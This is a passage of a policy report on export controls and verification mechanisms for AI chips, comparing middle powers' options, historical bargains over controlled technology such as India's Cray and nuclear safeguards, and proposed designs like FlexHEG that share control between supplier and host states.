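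| Malaysia | A permit rule and action against blacklisted companies | No exemption so far | Its own permits |
| Brazil | Nothing | A new licence requirement | Monthly reports by exempt American companies |
| South Korea | No public promise on monitoring | More than 260,000 chips announced | None announced |
| European Union | Planned purchases and aligned security requirements | A promise to facilitate exports | Not yet defined |
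| Canada | Nothing public on monitoring | Computing on its territory, partly American-run | None announced |

### Which strategies improve the terms

Chatham House describes four strategies for middle powers: specialise, align, share and hedge. They are meant to secure access to AI in general and are less useful for controlling who can monitor or stop a chip.

A country that specialises becomes hard to replace in one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands has through ASML. This gives it a way to retaliate if a supplier switches off its chips, but stopping exports of lithography machines or memory would also hurt other buyers, including the country's own customers. Specialisation is more useful as leverage before the country buys chips. South Korea, for example, could offer a guaranteed supply of memory in exchange for a promise that no chip it receives will need an American licence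 to run. Chatham House recommends a similar exchange with AI companies. It also warns governments to protect the assets that give them this leverage from foreign takeover, citing Google's purchase of the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014.

Aligning with the United States gets a country chips quickly but weakens its bargaining power. The Emirates could ask for terms while they had a choice of partners. Now that their data centres depend on American hardware, they would find it much harder to resist a new condition. A country that aligns should therefore use its first agreement to secure the written guarantees that Chatham House recommends, and these should cover tracking. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates may have done this, but their agreements are unpublished, so other buyers can't use them as precedents.

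Sharing looks like the most useful strategy for dealing with hardware controls. Several states could jointly fund a laboratory to inspect chips and firmware, run landmark servers together, and refuse any supplier that insists on being able to disable chips remotely. Taking apart 300 sample chips would cost about $9 million, which is a lot for one ministry but little for the European Union. A supplier would also lose more by refusing a bloc than by refusing Canada alone.

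Coordination is difficult because a better private offer can tempt any member away. Singapore is already seeking its own arrangement, though the other four countries on the November list have the same complaint. American companies are exempt from the licence requirement, so a government can also get chips sooner by inviting Microsoft than by waiting for its neighbours. Chatham House expects small groups to coordinate more easily than large ones, but a small group has less to offer Nvidia.

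Hedging, or buying from several suppliers, protects a country against the decisions of any one company. If Nvidia demanded hourly data on each chip's use, Japan could order more from AMD. To protect itself against Washington, a country needs a supplier outside American jurisdiction, but Chatham House warns that mixing American and Chinese systems may make both governments suspicious. India's supercomputer deal, Joshi's example of managed interdependence, combines sharing and hedging, but an American company still signs the firmware.

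### Alternatives to American chips

Huawei makes the best-known alternative to Nvidia's chips. Its Ascend 910C performs roughly 800 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about four-fifths of the H100's 989 trillion. In September 2025, Huawei planned to release the next generation, the Ascend 950, in 2026 with a speed of about 1,000 trillion eight-bit operations a second. That is about half the 1,979 trillion of the H100, which Nvidia announced in 2022. Nvidia's B200 performs about 4,500 trillion.

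Huawei compensates for its weaker chips by linking more of them. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimated in 2025 that a system of 384 Ascends had about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip system but used nearly four times the electricity. That could be tolerable for a country with cheap power and few other options. Getting enough chips is the harder problem. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and would sell most of them in China. Output has probably grown since, but Chinese companies pay smugglers for hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips, which suggests that they can't easily buy enough at home.

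American law also applies to these chips. In May 2025 BIS warned that Huawei had probably made its leading Ascend chips with American technology in breach of the controls, so anyone using them might face penalties. China's commerce ministry replied that anyone who helped enforce the warning might be breaking Chinese law. A Malaysian data centre with customers in both countries could therefore be penalised by one government for obeying the other.

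Domestic chips can give a host state the keys, but they don't yet replace an H100 for training large models. The South Korean company FuriosaAI sells RNGD, a chip designed to run trained models. It performs 256 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about a quarter of an H100's rate, and uses 180 watts. That could suit a ministry's chatbot or a hospital's transcription service. But TSMC makes the chip, so Washington could still restrict its sale.

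Older chips avoid controls that require newer hardware. An A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it takes about 3.2 of them to match one H100. At 400 watts each, they would draw about 1,270 watts, compared with 700 for the H100. The A100 also lacks confidential computing, which makes it a poor choice for patient records, and the United States still controls its export.

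| Option | Speed compared with an H100 | Supply | Main legal or political risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | About 80% | Mostly sold in China | American penalties; Chinese control of firmware |
| FuriosaAI RNGD | About 26%, for running models | Far smaller than Nvidia's | American law covers chips made at TSMC |
| Used A100 | About 32% | Mostly second-hand | American export rules still apply |
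| Rented American chips | Same chip, same speed | Depends on the cloud company | The operator or its government can end the service |

Renting is the quickest option and gives the customer the least control. A Brazilian laboratory could rent H100s in the United States without an export licence for the chips, and would not have to report their location to Nvidia. But the operator could see the laboratory's account and close it, as Microsoft did to Nayara Energy. Renting makes sense for short experiments and for work that the laboratory can move elsewhere within days.

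### Whether controls drive buyers to China

Opponents of American controls often say that restrictions send customers to Huawei. Brazil is now the best evidence for this. On 3 December 2026, *Governo brasileiro negocia uso de chips chineses de inteligência artificial* (Machado da Costa, 2026) reported that Serpro, the federal government's computing company, had finished testing Huawei equipment and was negotiating its installation. The United States had imposed its licence requirement two weeks earlier.

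Brazil wanted a Chinese option before November. In August the government was already planning two AI supercomputers, one American and one Chinese, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Lula muda planos e deve gastar R$ 2 bi em dois supercomputadores* (2026). The Brazilian Report's *Brazil's AI supercomputer tender, decoded* (2026) describes a machine meant not to depend on any single supplier. The new rule may have strengthened Brazil's wish for a Chinese option and has made the policy easier to defend at home, but Brazil has not cancelled its American purchase.

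Egypt may be another example. InfoMoney's *Huawei mira contrato de IA no Egito* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Huawei was bidding to supply AI chips and data centres there, which alarmed Washington. Egypt has needed American licences for advanced chips since 2023. But Huawei was still only bidding, and its low prices or financing could attract Egypt even without American controls.

Malaysia shows how Washington can discourage such purchases. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips. Her office withdrew the statement a day later, after American officials noticed it, and the trade ministry said the installation was not a government project. In the Gulf, American restrictions moved G42 away from Huawei because Washington offered better chips in return.

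The United States still leads the market as a whole. Joshi cites a CNAS finding that Nvidia supplied chips for 52% of the AI infrastructure projects CNAS tracked worldwide. So far, controls seem to have led some governments to add a Chinese supplier as insurance while still using American chips. If Huawei can produce many more chips for export, these governments could replace American chips with Chinese ones.

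These cases mostly show how buyers react to licences and blacklists, so they are weak evidence of how buyers would react to controls inside the chip. China is the only country known to have rejected American AI chips while citing hidden tracking or shutdown functions, and it had its own industry to promote. Brazil would face the same uncertainty about hidden functions if it bought from Huawei, because it would have to trust Huawei's circuits and firmware keys instead of Nvidia's.

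## Earlier bargains over controlled technology

Governments have argued for decades over the conditions attached to controlled technology, although no buyer is known to have bargained with the US government over a control inside an AI chip. India bought its first supercomputer under American rules about who could use it. India also refused to sign the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then invited international inspectors into most of its power reactors on negotiated terms. Argentina and Brazil, once nuclear rivals, have inspected each other's plants for more than 30 years.

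### The Cray in New Delhi

In 1985 Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi asked President Reagan for a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. A supercomputer could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, while less powerful computers took more than 150. The same machine could also help design nuclear weapons or break codes, and American officials feared that the technology would reach the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier.

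The two governments spent a year deadlocked over safeguards. Washington wanted American operators and surprise inspections, which India said would infringe its sovereignty. By December 1986 observers widely believed that Washington had dropped both demands, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. Reagan approved the resulting agreement in a letter to Gandhi, now in the National Security Archive (1987). India wanted a dual-processor machine from Cray, the leading American supercomputer maker, but settled for the single-processor X-MP/14, the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* reported. The machine went into service at NCMRWF, India's centre for medium-range weather forecasting, in March 1989.

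Accounts of the conditions there disagree. Jagadish Shukla, a climate scientist who worked on the project, recalls fences, armed guards and a rule that admitted only Cray employees and American citizens. He was the only exception, according to *Truth bombs about climate change* (Chintan Girish Modi, 2025). These conditions are much stricter than the 1986 press report suggests, though Shukla was writing almost four decades later. But *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that the machine remained under direct American security until 1994, which supports part of his account.

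India got its forecasts, and the limits on use kept the Cray away from weapons designers, as the United States wanted. Auerbach, in a 1993 article reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery* (2021), cites an Indian press report that engineers working on combat aircraft and missiles had asked to use the machine and were turned away.

This record did not help India buy a second machine. Cray built one for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore in about 1990, but American officials argued for two years over how to prevent its use for weapons. India withdrew in December 1992. The $10 million computer stayed on Cray's factory floor, where technicians used it to test spare parts.

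### What PARAM changed

India's best-known response was PARAM, a supercomputer from the government's new Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC). India decided on a national programme in 1987 and founded C-DAC in August 1988, after Washington had approved the weather Cray but before it went into service. C-DAC's *Supercomputing in India* gives the simpler, popular version, in which the United States denied India a supercomputer and India then built its own. Patnaik's *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East* names delays in getting the Cray as a major motive, along with confidence in Indian engineers.

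C-DAC linked 256 small processors, each with a claimed peak of 4.25 million operations a second. The theoretical total was

256 × 4.25 million ≈ 1.09 billion operations a second

In real applications, PARAM ran at 100 to 200 million calculations per second. C-DAC still delivered it in 1991, on time and within budget. According to Auerbach, a PARAM cost $350,000 when a basic Cray cost $10 million. Universities in Canada, Britain and Germany also bought PARAMs.

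Cray's representatives complained that Washington had created a competitor. Gary Milhollin, who campaigned for tight controls, took India's need to build its own computer as a sign that the policy had succeeded in making a better one hard to get. Both had a point, since India gained a machine it could use for anything, including nuclear research, but still wanted Crays. By 1996 the weather centre had tried its forecasting program on PARAM and two other Indian computers. An engineer who had helped move the program, and had since joined Cray's new owner, said the results were inexact. C-DAC's director disputed his account, but the weather centre bought Crays in 2001, 2006 and 2017.

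PARAM was probably not the main reason that later purchases became easier. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, explains that the controls worked while supercomputers were large, few and dependent on their makers for support. By the early 1990s ordinary workstations were reaching the restricted speeds, and American manufacturers were lobbying for change. In 1993 the Clinton administration raised its definition of a supercomputer from 195 million to 2,000 million theoretical operations a second.

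India still needed licences for the faster machines, and the conditions gave its government a new role. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*, buyers in the group of countries that included India generally had to sign a security plan. If the buyer was a university or a military body, its own government would usually certify the plan and pass it to the American embassy. The exporter could explain the process but not handle the document. The host government thus vouched for the buyer, which was less humiliating than having foreigners guard the computer. American officials could check the computers after delivery, but *Export Controls*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the way officials carried out these checks reduced their value.

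### India's nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises only countries that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. Every other member must renounce nuclear weapons and place all its nuclear material under International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection. India called this discriminatory and refused to join. After India tested a device in 1974, the main nuclear exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose rules eventually closed most nuclear trade to India.

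India had also learned that a long-term supply agreement could fail. The United States had built two reactors at Tarapur, near Mumbai, and agreed to supply their fuel, but then stopped. *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement* (Chellaney, 2010) dates the cut-off to the mid-1970s. The dispute lasted until France took over the supply in 1982.

In July 2005 the United States and India agreed on terms for resuming civilian nuclear trade. India would separate its civilian and military facilities and open the civilian ones to inspectors. The United States would change its law and persuade the other nuclear suppliers to make an exception for India. *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (Indian Ministry of External Affairs, 2006) set out the separation plan. India offered to open 14 of its 22 thermal power reactors, counting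 those under construction, which would raise the inspected share of thermal capacity from 19% to 65% by 2014. It excluded the other eight and its experimental fast breeder reactors from inspection, and reserved the right to decide which future reactors were civilian.

India wanted an uninterrupted fuel supply in exchange for accepting inspections with no end date. The United States promised to write fuel assurances into the bilateral agreement and to help India negotiate a supply agreement with the IAEA. It also promised to support a fuel reserve large enough to cover disruptions over the reactors' lifetimes. If supplies still failed, it and India would convene friendly suppliers such as Russia, France and the United Kingdom to restore them.

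The safeguards agreement, published as the IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009), limits what inspectors can do and learn.

- India alone decides which facilities to add to the inspection list.
- Inspectors examine sensitive designs in India if India asks, and the documents need not leave the country.
- The IAEA may not pass on what it learns to other states, apart from limited reports to its governing board and some information that the board decides to publish.
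- Inspectors may not operate a plant or tell its staff to carry out a particular operation.

A table in the agreement also caps routine visits to a reactor according to how much nuclear material it holds, handles or could produce, measured in "effective kilograms", which are weighted by usefulness for weapons. For example, inspectors may visit a reactor rated at 12 effective kilograms up to three times a year. Above 60, there is no cap and inspectors have a right of access at all times. A typical Indian power reactor can make roughly 100 kilograms of plutonium a year, so the caps protect small reactors much more than large ones. For large reactors, India has to rely on a general promise to keep inspections to the minimum needed.

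If foreign fuel supplies stop, India may take "corrective measures" to keep its reactors running. The agreement uses this phrase only in its preamble and does not define it. Indian officials could present it as protection against another Tarapur, while other governments could read it as leaving permanent inspections in place. Chellaney (2008), in *India-IAEA Safeguards Agreement Fact Sheet*, objected that outside the preamble the text contained little specific to India and largely followed a 1968 model for states without nuclear weapons. This describes the drafting fairly, but the 1968 model covers only listed facilities. India did not accept the safeguards on all peaceful nuclear activities that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires of its non-nuclear members.

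The exception from the Nuclear Suppliers Group was the hardest part to get, because the group decides by consensus. The last dispute was over whether cooperation should end automatically if India tested another bomb. Pacific Forum (2019) recounts that Austria and Ireland held out after Switzerland and New Zealand had accepted a revised text. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) includes no automatic cut-off. It records India's testing moratorium as a voluntary commitment and lets any member call for consultations if circumstances change. Each government could then decide how much to sell.

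The bargain has lasted 18 years. India has bought uranium from Russia, Kazakhstan, Canada and others, and no supplier is known to have repeated the Tarapur cut-off. American companies have gained less, partly because a 2010 Indian law exposed equipment suppliers to claims after an accident. They have yet to build a reactor in India under the agreement. India has since changed its liability rules, and in August 2026 the American nuclear industry was preparing comments on draft regulations for private nuclear plants, according to *US nuclear industry set to make detailed submissions to India on* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

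### Arms inspections and encrypted radios

End-use monitoring of weapons more closely resembles location checks on chips, because in both cases the supplier wants to know where its goods are after delivery. American law requires such monitoring for arms sold abroad. India had accepted it sale by sale since the late 1990s, and in July 2009 the Indian and American governments announced standard wording for future contracts. They never signed a separate agreement, so the wording takes effect when India accepts it as part of a purchase.

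The opposition walked out of parliament, accusing the government of compromising India's sovereignty. Arun Jaitley, the opposition leader in the upper house, said the foreign minister's statement made "a very disturbing reading" (Rajya Sabha (2009)). The minister, S.M. Krishna, replied that the arrangement did not limit India's "sovereign choice" of which weapons to buy, according to Rediff's *G-8 resolution not legally binding* (2009). He did not address the main complaint, which was about American access to weapons India had already bought.

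Chellaney (2009), in *Factsheet on U.S-India accord on end-use monitoring*, also objected that American weapons need American maintenance, so the seller keeps its leverage for as long as the buyer uses them. Inspections are a small part of that leverage, since India would have depended on American spare parts even without them.

India's Ministry of External Affairs later told parliament that the formula provided for joint consultations and did not let the United States inspect unilaterally. Outsiders cannot check this, because neither government published the text. *India, U.S. Agree on Defense Trade Monitoring* (Abramson and Horner) reports that a State Department official confirmed in August 2009 that the wording was final but not public. The arrangement has nevertheless survived changes of government, including the 2014 election of the party that had led the protests. India has bought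 American transport aircraft, patrol aircraft and helicopters under it.

In September 2018 India also signed the Communications Compatibility and Security Agreement, or COMCASA, which lets it receive American encrypted radios and data links. India had bought American military aircraft without this equipment and fitted commercial systems instead. Indian governments had resisted the standard American agreement for years. Critics feared that the equipment would let the United States track Indian ships or read their messages, that American inspectors would enter Indian bases, and that the equipment would not work with Russian weapons.

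Indian officials said they had obtained an India-specific version of the agreement, under which the United States may not share data from the systems without India's consent. The text is secret, so critics cannot check that assurance either. The ten-year agreement runs until 2028.

COMCASA is the nearest precedent for a chip that needs a licence. Secure American radios use cryptographic keys that the United States controls, and a radio without current keys loses access to the secure network. India accepted that dependence for equipment on its American-made aircraft and ships, but continued to use its own and other countries' systems elsewhere. Losing a radio link would harm an operation but the aircraft could still fly, whereas a chip without a licence would be useless.

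### The story about GPS in 1999

According to a popular account, during the 1999 Kargil conflict with Pakistan, the Indian army asked the United States for GPS data on the area, Washington refused, and India resolved to build its own navigation satellites so that it would never depend on Washington again. Indian newspapers often repeat this account, usually without naming the officials who made and refused the request. No public document is known to record the exchange.

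The simplest version of the story is unlikely because GPS satellites broadcast their signals and receivers only pick them up, so Indian soldiers at Kargil could use the civilian signal without permission. In 1999 the United States was deliberately degrading that signal worldwide, which limited its accuracy to about 100 metres, and it kept a more precise encrypted signal for its own forces and selected allies. The story could have grown from a US refusal to give India the keys to the encrypted signal, or other information such as maps or satellite images.

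The United States stopped deliberately degrading civilian GPS signals in May 2000. In 2007 it announced that its next generation of GPS satellites would not be able to do so. Removing a capability from the hardware is much harder to reverse than a promise not to use it, which a later government could withdraw.

Even without proof of a past refusal, India worried that it could be denied GPS in the future. It approved its own regional navigation system, now called NavIC, in 2006 and completed the first set of seven satellites in 2016. But NavIC used imported atomic clocks, and several of them failed. By mid-2025 the government reported that only four satellites could provide full positioning, the minimum a receiver normally needs. Most Indian users still depend heavily on GPS, so NavIC is better understood as insurance against losing GPS than as a replacement for it.

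### Two rivals and a row of covered centrifuges

Argentina and Brazil also rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty for decades, and each developed uranium enrichment in secret. Enrichment can make reactor fuel or material for a bomb, so each had reason to fear the other. Their civilian presidents began visiting each other's nuclear sites in the late 1980s. In 1991 the two countries created a joint agency, ABACC, which sends inspectors from each country to check the other's facilities.

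Neither country supplies the technology it inspects, and each accepts the same intrusion it imposes. The inspectors come from nuclear programmes much like the ones they visit, so they know where to look. A four-party agreement with the IAEA, in force since 1994, reduces the risk that two friendly governments will overlook each other's violations. The two agencies coordinate their inspections and share some equipment, but the IAEA reaches its own conclusions. The arrangement continued after Argentina joined the treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

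It did not prevent a dispute in 2004 over Brazil's new enrichment plant at Resende. Brazil had put panels around its centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, and said inspectors could steal commercial secrets if they saw the design. The IAEA wanted to see enough to rule out diversion of nuclear material. Some outsiders also suspected that Brazil was hiding the foreign origin of its technology.

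Inspectors can learn a lot about an enrichment plant without seeing a centrifuge, because the uranium that enters must equal the uranium that leaves or remains inside. Suppose a plant receives 1,000 kg of natural uranium, of which 0.711% is the useful isotope, uranium-235. It makes fuel at 4% and leaves waste at 0.3%. The amount of fuel should be

1,000 × (0.711 − 0.3)/(4 − 0.3) ≈ 111 kg

If inspectors find only 100 kg of fuel and the rest is in neither the waste nor the machines, someone may have diverted it. But this accounting would not reveal undeclared uranium that entered through one hidden pipe and left through another. The inspectors therefore cared about the pipes and valves as well as the machines.

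Late in 2004, Brazil and the IAEA agreed that Brazil would keep the centrifuges largely covered but let inspectors see more of the surrounding pipes, valves and connections. This protected Brazil's design and gave the IAEA access it considered sufficient, though not the direct view it had wanted. The plant opened in 2006.

### What made conditions acceptable

| Bargain | What the buyer or host gained | Who checked what | Did it last? |
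|---|---|---|---|
| Weather Cray | A supercomputer for forecasts | American security, over access and use | Until about 1994 |
| India's nuclear bargain | Fuel and reactor trade | IAEA, over listed facilities | Yes, since 2008 |
| End-use monitoring | American weapons | The United States, through joint consultations | Yes, since 2009 |
| COMCASA | Encrypted communications equipment | The United States, on secret terms | Yes; due to expire in 2028 |
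| Civilian GPS | Free positioning | Nobody | Yes, but India built a backup |
| ABACC | Trust between neighbours | Each country and the IAEA | Yes, since 1991 |
| Resende | A working plant with a protected design | ABACC and the IAEA, over material and pipes | Yes, since 2004 |

Reciprocity mattered most to ABACC. Between unequal partners, it meant that the weaker side could wait for the stronger side to meet its commitments before meeting its own. India did not have to file its list of civilian facilities until it judged that the necessary conditions were in place, and by then the suppliers had changed their rules. In the bargaining over the second Cray, India had nothing similar to withhold and could only walk away from the deal.

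A neutral inspector helps, but the 2009 arms arrangement between the United States and India has lasted without one. The United States inspects the equipment it supplied, as it would with chips. India tolerated this partly because the terms were close to those the United States asks of other buyers and partly because inspections required consultation. Neutrality matters more when the inspector sees something valuable. For example, Brazil was reluctant to show its centrifuges even to an international agency.

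Limits on what inspectors could see therefore had to be specific. India could keep sensitive designs in the country, and Brazil could leave its panels up. These limits worked because each inspector had another way to check what it needed to know. The panels would have been much harder to accept if the IAEA had been unable to measure the uranium at Resende.

Assured supply mattered most to India, which had already lost its supply of nuclear fuel. India got written commitments, the right to build a fuel reserve and a choice of suppliers. The choice of suppliers is probably the strongest of these, because Russia could keep selling if the United States stopped. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* notes that the 2008 exception left nuclear trade with India almost entirely to individual governments.

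Status is harder to measure. India never became a recognised nuclear-weapon state, but under the 2005 statement it was to have the same responsibilities and benefits as other leading countries with advanced nuclear technology. That let Indian leaders defend inspections as a mark of status. Shukla, by contrast, remembers the Cray as "a very ordinary computer" sold at full price, according to ThePrint's *Indian-born scientist wrote to Obama on fossil fuel lobby*. The AI Diffusion Rule's tiers caused similar resentment before they limited any shipments.

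In the arrangements that lasted, inspectors could monitor the technology but not disable it. The safeguards agreement even forbids them to direct a reactor's staff. COMCASA comes closest to an exception, but its keys control only the aircraft's radio. This pattern tentatively supports a distinction between monitoring chips and disabling them. However, there are only seven cases, and India usually had alternatives, such as Russian weapons, French reactors or a Japanese supercomputer. Those alternatives may explain the good terms better than any feature of the inspections does.

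### Where the comparison with chips fails

The IndiaAI Mission alone offers more than 38,000 chips, while India's separation plan covered 22 thermal power reactors. Inspectors can keep track of every reactor individually, but they would have to rely on samples or automated checks for chips, which, unlike reactors, can be smuggled through countries such as Malaysia.

Negotiators of a chip agreement would also have much less time. Almost four years passed between the 2005 statement and India's safeguards agreement taking effect. If the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months, it grows about 24-fold in that time. The chips in use when talks began would then supply about 4% of the total at the end. A reactor runs for 40 years or more, which is long enough to justify a detailed agreement about that one site. An agreement on chips would have to cover chip models that nobody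 had yet designed.

A supplier can change a chip overnight with a firmware update, which it cannot do to an inspected reactor. Material accounting also helped inspectors at Resende, because diverted uranium leaves a gap in the accounts. Computation has no equivalent check, since someone can copy a trained model without changing the original.

PARAM is a poor guide to escaping today's controls. C-DAC built nearly everything else itself but imported the processors, which it could do because they were ordinary parts that American rules did not restrict. GAO later found that no proposed measure of computer performance would solve the problem of clustering uncontrolled components. Developers of large AI models already link thousands of chips, and the chips they most want are controlled. India could still link many weaker processors, but it would be competing with clusters built the same way from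 far better parts.

The nuclear bargains also relied on institutions that AI lacks. When India signed its agreement, the IAEA was half a century old and had a statute, trained inspectors and decades of practice in measuring nuclear material. No AI treaty defines a forbidden use of chips or gives an international body the right to enter a data centre. AI also lacks the reciprocity of ABACC, which began with two countries that both had enrichment plants to inspect. The United States has not offered to let Indian inspectors check the chips in Virginia.

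## Designs that share control between supplier and host

There is no inspectorate for AI chips that both a supplier and a host would trust, so engineers have tried to build some of that trust into the equipment. Their designs divide control of landmarks, firmware and keys among several parties so that no single government controls them all. Most of these designs exist only on paper. They could remove some of a host's objections, but the United States would still decide who may buy future chips.

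### Who runs the landmarks

Neither government wants to rely on landmark servers that the other could tamper with. Avellar and Grunewald propose that chip makers such as Nvidia and AMD run the servers, but this would not reassure India.

The two governments could instead set up three landmarks in Mumbai. Each government would run one, and a neutral body would run the third. A chip would pass if two of the three recorded a fast enough reply. Neither government could change the result alone by falsifying its own server's clock, whether India wanted to pass an absent chip or the United States wanted to fail one that was present. Either could still cheat with the neutral body's help, so both would want a say in who ran it. The auditors that Avellar and Grunewald propose would not be neutral, because BIS would accredit them. The extra servers are affordable, since three complete networks would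 cost $37.5 million a year at the top of the published estimate.

A host can also limit what each reply reveals by delaying it. Suppose a chip in Delhi has to prove that it is outside Chinese-held territory, the nearest of which is 350 km away. A reply in 1 ms would show that the chip is within 100 km of the landmark. Delaying the reply to 3.4 ms would still let the chip pass, but would show only that it is within 340 km, an area nearly 12 times as large.

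*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests a more private version, in which the chip times the exchange itself without revealing its identity to the landmark. It then signs a statement that it is "in an allowable area". The supplier learns that the chip has passed but not which city it is in, and the landmark's operator cannot selectively ignore one owner's chips. The disadvantage for Washington is that the chip now checks its own location, so a smuggler who managed to alter the firmware could make a chip in Shenzhen sign the same statement.

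Control over attestation can be divided in a similar way. A verifier run by the host or a neutral body could receive the chip's full report and send the supplier state only the result. Nvidia would still decide which firmware was genuine.

### A processor that both sides can inspect

James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple propose putting a second processor between the AI chip and everything outside it. They call this a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned their 2025 reports on it.

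1. A sealed enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and the second processor, called the guarantee processor.
2. All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor.
3. The guarantee processor signs a receipt for each piece of work. To prove that a training run stayed under a limit, the processors involved add up their receipts and report only that the total was below it.
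4. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the secret keys. In some versions it also destroys the AI chip.

The designers keep the tamper circuit separate so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

The host could inspect the guarantee processor's design and firmware, which would be open source. A hidden function in the AI chip could not contact an outside server unless the guarantee processor let the message through. The function could still shut the chip down on a timer, however, because the host would know no more about the chip's circuitry than before.

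Rival states would also have to trust the same processor. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that these states could review an existing design in detail or create a new one together. If they cannot cooperate that closely, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would work only while the two processors gave matching outputs. A back door in one processor could not leak data unless the other had it too, so India could trust the device with its data as long as the blocs did not collude. But either bloc could stop the device by making its own processor give a wrong answer, so the design protects a host's secrets better than its supply of computing.

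Inspectors would watch the factories and test perhaps one finished device in 1,000. If someone had tampered with n devices, the chance of testing at least one of them would be

1 − 0.999^n

The test has a 63% chance of finding at least one altered device if 1,000 have been altered, but under 10% if 100 have. It would be weak against someone who wanted to alter only the chips going to one ministry, so Aarne and Petrie propose assigning devices to customers at random.

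Who can stop a FlexHEG chip depends on its configuration. If the chip only verifies, the owner can refuse to prove anything and the chip keeps working. If it enforces rules, the guarantee processor blocks forbidden work. The processor may also stop the chip if the owner does not install an update about every three months, which would give the states that sign updates the same power as a licence issuer. The designers acknowledge that states could see binding international rules as violating their sovereignty. They think verification without forced updates comes closest to their original aim, a device that never has to report to an authority. However, some owners would then leave security flaws unpatched.

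One compromise is to let chips always do some minimum of computing, which the designers compare to a bill of rights. After a licence or update expired, a chip would still run in small clusters or do work that authorities had already approved. A hospital in Chennai could keep using an approved diagnostic model during a dispute, while a company training a large model would have to stop. But nobody could reliably correct a mistake in the rules for this minimum later, and the designers expect them to be too difficult to include in early versions.

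Aarne and Petrie compare verification with enforcement using a simple model of two rival blocs. Keeping an agreement is worth 1 to each bloc, and losing a race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. Winning a race is worth W, d is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and p is the chance that the first bloc to break the agreement wins. Neither bloc gains by breaking it if

W × (1 − d) × p < 1

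If W is 1.5 and d is 0.1, the agreement holds as long as p is below about 0.74. Aarne and Petrie expect verification to keep p near one half, because the other bloc can respond as soon as it detects a violation. If the rules were enforced, a bloc that secretly bypassed them could get further ahead while its rival's chips remained restricted.

This result favours verification, which a middle power would also find easier to accept. But the model assumes each side can respond in kind. A state with its own chip industry could leave the agreement by making chips without the guarantee processor, while India would have only the chips it had bought.

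FlexHEG could also restrict the supplier. A developer could send an encrypted model to Indian chips on terms that neither side could change later. India could not copy the model or remove its safeguards, and the developer could not withdraw it. A hospital with such a copy would have kept its service in June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide. Washington could still forbid the developer to send the model.

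The designers expect strong physical security and verification methods to take several years to develop. Ansari adds that the guarantee processor is a single point of failure, and that nobody has published how much routing everything through it would slow the chip.

### Checks from outside the chip

A host that distrusts the chip's makers may prefer evidence that does not come from the chip. Baker and colleagues examine network taps, which copy the data moving between chips or out of the building, and sensors, which measure physical signs such as power use. Operators could add some versions to existing chips. Both are separate devices that do not need the chip's keys or give anyone a new way to stop the chip.

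*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a gateway that sends the verifier only hashes of the traffic entering and leaving a data centre, while the host keeps the original data. The verifier later picks hashes at random, and the host reruns the matching work in a secure facility to show that it declared the work accurately. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

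Hidden work shows up only when its results leave through the gateway, so a ministry could train a forbidden model and use it on the same site undetected. The design also depends on someone watching the building for other cables and radio links. If those watchers were American, India might find them as unwelcome as the guards around its first Cray. The gateway's designers think a small team could build a demonstration device within months.

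Power readings can show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing. Running 10,000 H100s at their full 700 watts for 30 days uses about 5 gigawatt-hours. If the meter shows that total but the declared jobs should have used only 3.5 gigawatt-hours, the operator has to explain the other 30%. A monthly total reveals much less than the hourly record that Fleet Intelligence sends to Nvidia. But the check requires predicting how much power a given job should use, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

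More detailed electrical readings might identify what work a chip is doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current supplied to an Nvidia H200, some taken while the chip was running training hidden in work declared as serving users. A verifier would have to extend this method from one chip to thousands, and a host would want to know what else the readings revealed about lawful work.

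Interviews and whistleblower programmes need little new technology, so they could start soonest. But an American programme that rewarded Indian engineers for reporting on their government's data centres would look like espionage. An international office could run such a programme instead and accept reports only about the kinds of violation both countries had agreed to cover.

Inspectors would still have to visit, if only to check that nobody had bypassed the taps and sensors. Ansari argues that verification equipment needs to reveal tampering, as nuclear seals do, but doesn't need to withstand every attack. Inspectors from both states could check the seals together a few times a year. This would suit large, declared data centres, but it would not reveal where a smuggled chip had gone, so Washington would still want location checks.

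### Dividing the signing keys

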